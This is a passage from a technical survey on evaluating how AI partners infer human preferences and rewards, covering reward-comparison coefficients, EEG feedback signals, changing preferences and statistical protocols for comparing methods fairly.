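4. Improve the first policy in small steps by shifting probability towards the more valuable actions. Keep K of the resulting policies, in order from worst to best.
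5. Run all K policies from each starting situation, score them with the candidate reward, and compare the resulting order with the known one.

PPAC = (1/N) × Σ Cᵢ

Cᵢ is the Spearman rank correlation for starting situation i. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. If K is 5 and the candidate reward swaps the best two policies, two differences are 1 and the correlation is 0.9. If it instead drops the best policy to third place, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, and the correlation is 0.7. With one starting situation of each kind, PPAC is 0.8.

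Wang and colleagues tested both coefficients on rewards of known quality. They used two tasks, DoorKey, in which an agent on a grid fetches a key and opens a door, and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot runs. TAC gave the same scores in both.

| Candidate reward | TAC | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
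| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the rewards much better. But the comparison put TAC at a disadvantage, because every pair compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one. If some pairs had included a path that pursued the unrelated goal, TAC might have detected the bonus. The last row is also odd, since an uninformative reward should score near 0. In DoorKey, this is likely because a constant positive reward adds up the longer the agent takes, which favours slower policies.

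No people took part in this experiment, and its assumptions suit trained agents better than people. Wang and colleagues treat all the preferred paths as the work of one expert who acts optimally, but a person may prefer one clip only because the other is worse. If the estimate of the expert's values is poor, the policies may not improve at each step, and the evaluator would compare the reward with a wrong ranking. Wang and colleagues also note that a high score is valid only for situations that the paths cover.

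### Reading the reaction from the brain

All these substitutes require someone to give instructions, state a preference or make comparisons. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia are trying to detect the person's reaction directly with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Uko (2026), in *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent*, describes the reaction they are looking for as an unspoken "That's not what I meant". Their paper, *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal-Action Ambiguity*, appeared online in IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics in August 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *KAIST, 뇌파로 AI 오류 수정…신경 가치 정렬 기술 개발*.

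The method relies on two signals that the brain produces when events differ from expectations. A Russian news report, *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека*, illustrates them with a person who asks for water. If the assistant brings coffee, it has the wrong goal, and the person's brain produces a reward prediction error. If a robot goes to the kitchen tap when there is a bottle on the table, it has the right goal but uses an unexpected method, and the brain produces a state prediction error. The researchers found different EEG patterns for the two errors and a third for both at once, and trained a neural network to tell the patterns apart. The AI reconsiders the goal after a reward prediction error, but keeps the goal and changes its method after a state prediction error.

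This could help distinguish a partner that misunderstood the person from one that understood but planned badly. In simulations, the system adapted faster than existing methods when the goal changed suddenly or part of the signal was missing. The researchers haven't yet demonstrated it on a freely moving robot, and EEG is sensitive to noise.

The signal is a much cruder measure of inference than a distance, because it can indicate that the partner's goal is wrong without identifying the right one or showing how far off the partner is. Many of the alarms can also be false. If a partner has the right goal 90% of the time and a detector judges each case correctly 80% of the time, the detector would raise a true alarm in 8% of cases and a false one in 18%, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real. The person's expectations can also be mistaken. If the bottle is empty and the person doesn't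 know it, the robot is right to use the tap, and changing its method would make things worse.

### Is there a fixed θ* to find?

The substitutes mostly assume that the person has a stable preference and that the difficulty is measuring it. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue instead that people's expectations and values keep changing in response to what an AI system does, and that satisfaction depends on both the results and how they compare with expectations. A robot might therefore do well to slow down for a while to rebuild someone's trust.

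If preferences do change, a partner can reduce its error without learning anything. Suppose a person starts with θ = 0.9 and a partner that always assumes 0.5 keeps making the even split. If the person gets used to this and their θ drifts to 0.6, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Tsoi and colleagues recognize the danger that a system able to improve someone's state of mind can also worsen it by the same means.

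Their evidence is preliminary and concerns a narrower claim. Students followed instructions to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that a robot's behaviour changes what people think of the robot, but not that it changes what they want.

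Tsoi and colleagues also keep the reward function fixed in their own mathematics. It has one component for the task and another for the person's satisfaction, which depends on a hidden mental state that includes trust and expectations. Only the mental state changes, so on this view, someone who wants more explanation from a robot they distrust has the same reward function as before. An evaluator could still compare θ̂ with a fixed θ*, but would also have to track the person's mental state and decide how to weigh satisfaction against progress on the task.

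The human and the robot may also have different models of the task. The fire in Sikes and colleagues' greenhouse example started because the person expected the robot to use a pail, not a hose. If that person had said that speed mattered most, that would have been sensible for a robot with a pail. Research on expectation alignment is based on the premise that people choose a reward with their own picture of the task in mind, while the robot pursues it in the real task. A stated θ* may therefore reflect false beliefs about the robot as well as preferences. A partner that matched it exactly would have an error of 0 but could still do something the person never wanted.

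These objections are strongest for long relationships and open-ended tasks. In a short, well-specified task, such as the 45-minute pizza sessions, preferences have less time to change, and the experimenter can show participants what the robot can do before asking what they want. The evaluator can also ask again at the end. If θ is measured on the same scale both times, replacing the first answer with the second changes the calculated error by at most the distance between the answers. A shift of 0.05 would hardly affect a comparison between partners with errors of 0.2 and 0.6, but it could reverse one between partners with errors of 0.20 and 0.22.

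## How should methods be compared?

A small difference between two methods' errors, such as 0.20 versus 0.22, can come from luck, an easier set of preferences, or a simulated human who happens to suit one of the methods. An evaluator can rule out most of these explanations in advance but few afterwards. The field doesn't seem to have a standard protocol for doing this, though individual studies have developed many parts of one.

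### Choosing the true rewards

The evaluator should first specify a distribution for θ*, draw a few hundred values from it, and test every method on those same values. Otherwise, one method could have less regret only because its humans were easier to serve. In the office-supplies game, for example, the partner's worst choice loses 5 if θ* is 0.5 and 72 if θ* is 0.9. Specifying the distribution also lets the partner start with a matching belief, which is necessary for proper scores to favour honest beliefs.

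Comparisons should include some true rewards that are missing from the partner's list of candidates, but many experiments don't. In the simulation in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023), a human and a robot clear three types of object from a shared workspace, and the human gets a reward between 1 and 10 for handling each type. The robot knows the numbers and only has to work out which number belongs to which type, so the true reward is always on its list.

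Which measure the evaluator can use depends on whether the partner's candidate rewards include the true one, θ*. If the candidates are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and θ* is 0.7, every candidate is off by at least 0.2, and the log score is infinite for every method. The energy score still works, giving 0.2 for a partner that is certain of 0.5 or of 0.9, and 0.1 for one that splits its belief equally between them. The evaluator should report cases where θ* is missing separately, because a method could do very well when θ* is listed and badly when it isn't. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) separates the two cases by testing robots that know the set of possible goals and robots that don't, over 967 combinations of preferences.

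Preferences can also change during a task. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants built on large language models (LLMs), includes such changes and notes that earlier benchmarks keep the user's preferences fixed. A partner that quickly becomes certain of the user's preferences would probably score better on the earlier benchmarks than on *AcCoRD*.

### Dividing by the error of a partner that learned nothing

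Raw errors from different tasks aren't comparable, because some tasks start with more to learn. Suppose θ is a list of k weights, each equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A candidate drawn from the partner's starting belief and the true value are then independent, and each weight has a variance of 1/3. The squared difference between them averages 2/3 per weight, so the expected squared distance is

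2k/3

The starting error is 2 for 3 features and about 6.7 for 10. A remaining squared distance of 1.5 is therefore 75% of the starting error with 3 features and about 22% with 10. If the ratio of remaining to starting error is above 1, the partner would have done better by ignoring the human, which can happen when its model of the human is wrong.

Dividing by the starting error also works for labels. If a partner gives the true dish a probability of 0.4, its error is 0.90 of the starting error when there are three equally likely dishes and 0.67 when there are ten.

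The evaluator has to use the same formula for both errors. A partner that reports a single estimate of 0 for every weight has an expected squared error of k/3. Dividing this by 2k/3 gives 1/2, so the partner would appear to have halved its error without watching the human.

It is also better to average over all the draws before dividing. With candidates 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the starting energy score is 0.22 if θ* is 0.9 but only 0.09 if θ* is 0.5, so dividing run by run would make the same error count two and a half times as much when θ* is 0.5. If the methods learn rewards of different forms, a standardised distance such as STARC can replace |θ − θ*|.

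### Testing with humans who break the assumptions

The decluttering study shows why one simulated human isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues proposed two Bayesian partners, one of which also seeks out informative situations. Both assume the human expects the robot to do its part perfectly. The researchers compared them with Fisac and colleagues' partner, which expects the human to teach, and with a partner that uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each partner worked with three simulated humans, each in a perfectly rational version and a noisy one with β = 1. The researchers scored each pair by the share of the best possible reward it earned in the last of six rounds, over 100 random sets of rewards.

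The new partners did best with a simulated human who expected the robot to do its part perfectly, while Fisac and colleagues' partner did best with one who taught. In both cases, the best partner's model of the human matched the simulated one, so we can't conclude much about the methods in general. The third simulated human, who treated the robot's next action as random, is a more informative test because none of the partners assumed a human like this. The new partners did best in this test too.

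That advantage didn't fully carry over to a second task, in which one player acts as bait for an enemy spaceship and the other shoots it. With rational humans who weren't teaching, Fisac and colleagues' partner did about as well as the information-seeking one. In a pilot in which five people cleared objects, the information-seeking partner reached 86% of the best possible reward in the final round, compared with 72% for the other Bayesian partner, 62% for the maximum-entropy partner and 48% for Fisac and colleagues' partner. Five people are too few to establish a ranking, and Zhao and colleagues ran no significance tests.

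None of these figures measures inference, because the study reports the team's reward rather than the error in the robot's belief. The average over humans would also depend on which humans the evaluator included. If two of the three had been teachers, a different partner might have had the highest average. The evaluator should therefore report every combination of method and human, and mark those in which the partner's human model is correct.

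At least one simulated human should have a systematic habit, not just make random mistakes. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north. If this person sets off east, which is equally efficient for reaching the shop and their workplace, a program that expects efficient routes can't tell where they are going, but one that has seen their earlier walks infers the workplace. In grid tests with habits like this, a program that expected optimal behaviour did little better than guessing, while programs trained on demonstrations were almost always right.

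An LLM can also play the human. *CollabBench* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.1 to role-play teammates with different profiles. Such a teammate may not follow the exponential rule, so a method that assumes this rule is less likely to pass just because the test was built on the same assumption. But the evaluator no longer knows exactly how θ* produces behaviour, and should check how often the LLM acts against its assigned profile.

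### Separating inference from planning

Giving the partner the true θ* tests its planner. To separate planning from inference more fully, the evaluator can also run each planner under three conditions: with a starting belief that never changes, with its own method's belief, and with the other method's belief.

In the office-supplies game with three equally likely candidates, a human with β = 1 makes one choice. Method A correctly assumes β = 1, but its cautious planner makes the even split unless its mean estimate is above 0.7 or below 0.3. Method B wrongly assumes the human is perfectly rational, but its planner picks the best option for its mean estimate. These are the average rewards.

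| Belief | A's cautious planner | B's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief, never updated | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| A's belief | 50.0 | 58.1 |
| B's belief | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| The true θ* | 70.7 | 70.7 |

As complete methods, A earns a reward of 50.0 and B earns 58.1, but A's inference is better. A's average energy score is 0.83 of the starting value. B's is 1.03, slightly worse than learning nothing, because B's belief is too confident when it is wrong. Giving A's belief to B's planner raises the reward to 58.1, so A's shortfall comes from its planner. The test with the true θ* would not have revealed this, because A's planner fails only when A's belief is uncertain.

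*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these controls to LLM agents with hidden preferences. A central program, the orchestrator, gives each agent an assignment and tries to maximize the group's total reward. The orchestrator has to infer preferences from behaviour, as in an assistance game, though this isn't one because each agent acts for itself. The paper's method, HARP, stores probabilities for each agent's possible preferences outside the language model and updates them by Bayes' rule.

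In a simulated ride-hailing service, drivers accepted or declined trips according to hidden rules. The researchers kept the dispatcher the same and changed only the beliefs it acted on. Its utility was 16.5 higher with learned beliefs than with the starting belief. Equally confident beliefs attached to the wrong drivers did worse than the starting belief, so the gain came from knowing which driver had which rule, not from confidence alone.

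Comparing methods with a control that never learns also shows whether a task can test inference. Shi and colleagues found that updating the belief didn't help in a game about agreeing on a pub, because the hidden preferences didn't determine the payoff. In a haggling game where the preferences did determine the payoff, updating reduced regret by 1.1 to 1.7. An evaluator who used only the pub game could have concluded that every method infers equally well.

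### Measuring along the way

The evaluator should plot the error against interaction steps, as Li and colleagues do, not just report the final value. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* instead records when the robot first guesses correctly and when it last guesses incorrectly. When the robot didn't know the set of possible goals, an existing method, GOOD, first guessed correctly about 24% of the way through, but it didn't keep to the correct goal and was still making wrong guesses at 60%.

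Results from early rounds also show how much reward a partner gives up to learn. In the decluttering study, the information-seeking partner sometimes did nothing in the first round so that it could watch the human, and earned less as a result. Zhao and colleagues' main measure, reward in the final round, leaves out this loss. The loss may be worth it over six rounds, but it would not be in a single round.

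Alongside the error, the evaluator should report a proper score, the regret, the task score and the human's effort. These rarely appear together. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) classified the main evaluation in 106 studies of systems that model other agents. The main evaluation was task success in 40 studies, prediction from recorded actions in 32, and inference of what the other agent currently thinks or feels in 25. In the remaining 9, a real person responded to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen, and only 2 of those compared the response with a suitable forecast. The sample wasn't random, so these shares don't describe the whole field.

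For LLM agents, *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) comes closer to a full set of measures. Its agents learn which of several skills each user prefers. The evaluation measures cumulative regret, how often the agent's most probable skill is the user's true favourite, and accuracy on new queries after learning has stopped. The second measure doesn't account for the agent's confidence, so it can't replace a proper score. The number of steps an agent needs is a separate matter. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that LLMs can generally uncover hidden preferences in conversation, and calls for methods that do so in fewer steps.

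Methods should be tested on changed tasks only after learning has stopped. The evaluator freezes the partner's belief, keeps θ* the same and changes the options, for example by replacing the even split of (50, 50) with (60, 60). If the belief kept updating, a method could correct a poor inference by learning from the new task, and the result would no longer show how useful the original inference was.

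Some methods can't be scored on every measure. *CooT* (2025) trains a partner to adapt to teammates with hidden reward functions by predicting the best response to their past behaviour. The partner chooses actions without explicitly estimating the reward, so an evaluator can measure its regret but has no reward estimate to score.

### Equal information, tuning and computing time

One method can outperform another because it had more to learn from. In the *GRAIL* grid tests, the programs that recognised habits had learned from seven demonstrations for each goal by actors with the same habits, while the program that assumed optimal behaviour had learned from the task's own reward. The result shows that such demonstrations are valuable, but not that Elhadad and colleagues' method uses them better than another method would.

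The evaluator can give every method exactly the same information by recording one set of human behaviour and replaying it. But a replay doesn't show how well a partner draws out information. Zhao and colleagues describe a dishwasher task with three bowls and one cup. If the robot takes the cup first, the human can only take bowls, and the robot learns nothing about which they prefer. If it takes a bowl first, the human can choose, and the pair earns 25 instead of 22. A fair comparison therefore needs both a replay, to compare inference, and live interaction with the same number of steps for each method, to compare the complete methods.

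Tuning can affect results just as much. Laidlaw and colleagues' first version of PPO built 0.0% of the goal house. Removing its memory component, adjusting the reward and adding the goal-prediction objective raised this to 7.2%. If they had stopped at the first version, AssistanceZero's lead would have looked even larger. Each method should get the same number of tuning attempts, on true rewards that don't appear in the final test.

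Methods should also differ in only one respect at a time. Shi and colleagues report that a version of their loop that stored its beliefs as text had 14 to 51 times the regret of their best method. But the best method also had a bonus for informative assignments, which the text version lacked. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, removing the bonus raised the best method's regret from 0.360 to 0.985. The text version's regret was still at least five times that, so storing beliefs as numbers probably did help, but by much less than the reported 14- to 51-fold difference suggests.

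Computing time matters because a partner must respond while the human is waiting. In the ride-hailing task, updating one joint belief about all four drivers took 497 microseconds per event, compared with 7 microseconds for separate beliefs. Both are fast enough for four drivers, but the table for the joint belief grows exponentially with the number of drivers. When methods differ this much in computing time, the evaluator can compare them at several time limits.

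### How many runs are enough?

Results vary between runs because θ*, the human's mistakes and the partner's own random choices all vary. If the errors have a standard deviation of s over n runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly

average ± t × s / √n

where t is 2.26 for 10 runs and falls to 1.96 for large numbers. With s = 0.1, the intervals are as follows.

| Runs | 95% interval |
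|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.072 |
| 30 | ±0.037 |
| 100 | ±0.020 |
| 500 | ±0.009 |

Li and colleagues used 10 runs, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward parameters per condition. With this spread, 10 runs would be too few to distinguish an error of 0.20 from one of 0.22, but 500 would be enough.

Giving every method the same draws pays off here. The evaluator can subtract one method's error from the other's in each run and study the differences. If both methods have a standard deviation of s and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the differences have a standard deviation of

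s × √(2(1 − ρ))

If each method's scores have a standard deviation of s = 0.1 across runs, and paired runs have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the difference between methods has a standard deviation of 0.063, compared with 0.141 if the runs were unrelated. With 10 runs per method, pairing narrows the 95% confidence interval for the difference from ±0.094 to ±0.045, so a gap of 0.06 becomes detectable. Reaching the same precision without pairing would take about five times as many runs. Shi and colleagues used ten shared random seeds for this purpose and excluded older results in which each algorithm had its own seeds.

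The average difference can still depend on a few runs. When Shi and colleagues attached their method's beliefs to the wrong agents in a public-goods game, average regret rose to about the level of a method that never learns. Six of the ten runs weren't affected, so the whole increase came from the other four. Plotting every paired difference would show this.

The formula with t works poorly for small samples of lopsided scores. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws n results with replacement from the n observed and measures how much their average varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends resampling separately within each task and then pooling the tasks. The paper tests this method by drawing small sets of runs from a collection of 200 and counting how often the bootstrap intervals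 contain the value for the full collection. For scores pooled over many tasks, the intervals were good with as few as 10 runs per task but too narrow with 3. The bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs.

Elhadad and colleagues' results with noisy, inefficient actors illustrate both problems. With two possible goals and 10% of the route visible, the program designed for optimal behaviour had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.83 over 10 tasks, and one trained on demonstrations had 0.80. The standard deviations were 0.34 and 0.31, which give intervals of more than ±0.2, so the gap is too small to show which program is better. With 30% of the route visible, the trained program scored 1.0 on all ten tasks. A bootstrap would give that result an interval of zero width, because resampling perfect scores produces only perfect scores. But a program that failed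 a quarter of all tasks would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time.

The evaluator must also count the right thing. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tests every method on the same 60 simulated users for 60 sessions each, or 3,600 sessions per method. Sessions with the same user resemble one another. If their results have a correlation of r, the sessions carry as much information about the average as

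3,600 / (1 + 59r)

independent ones. This is about 520 if r is 0.1. Because every method meets the same users, the evaluator can average each user's sessions and compare the methods over 60 paired differences.

When an evaluation uses several measures, humans and tasks, one comparison is likely to look significant by chance, so the evaluator should name the main comparison before running any experiments. Jiang and Wang propose a strict version of this rule for predicting how people respond in a negotiation. The researcher records each forecast before choosing the system's move. A model passes only if its average error is lower than that of two simpler models, one that ignores the move and one that ignores the conversation, and the paired interval for each improvement lies entirely above zero.

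### A results table and how to read it

A comparison should have a table like the one below for each simulated human, with separate versions for when the true reward is on the partner's list of candidate rewards and when it isn't. Errors are divided by the starting error, so some entries are known in advance.

| Partner | Error, halfway | Error, final | Proper score | Regret | Task score | Human's actions | Regret, changed task |
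|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Told θ* | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | | |
| Method A | | | | | | | |
| Method B | | | | | | | |
| A's planner, B's belief | | | | | | | |
| B's planner, A's belief | | | | | | | |

The columns are likely to conflict. Jiang and Wang cite a 2014 study of an educational game in which a model got better at predicting new learners' responses, but the teaching policy chosen with it earned less reward. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) warns that an LLM agent may coordinate better or predict accurately without having represented what its partner is thinking.

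The evaluator should first set aside as unresolved any difference whose paired interval includes zero. For the rest, the evaluator should use the proper score to judge which method infers the reward better, and regret to judge which one helps more. The human's actions show how much work that help required. Neither the score nor regret should take priority, and when they disagree, the remaining rows and columns can suggest why.

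| Result for method A compared with B | Likely reason | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Better proper score, same regret | The extra knowledge didn't affect these choices | Regret on the changed task |
| Better proper score, more regret | A's planner is worse, or A is wrong where it matters most | Rows with exchanged beliefs |
| Worse proper score, less regret | A's planner is better, or A learned what these choices depend on | Rows with exchanged beliefs, then the changed task |
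| Better task score, more human actions | The human did more of the work | Regret with a penalty for the human's actions |
| Better only when its human model is correct | The simulator suits A | Tables for the other humans |

If method A has a better proper score and lower regret, even with humans who don't behave as it assumes, the evaluator can call it the better method for tasks like those tested. If it has these advantages only with the kind of human it was designed for, the evaluator should specify that kind of human in the claim.
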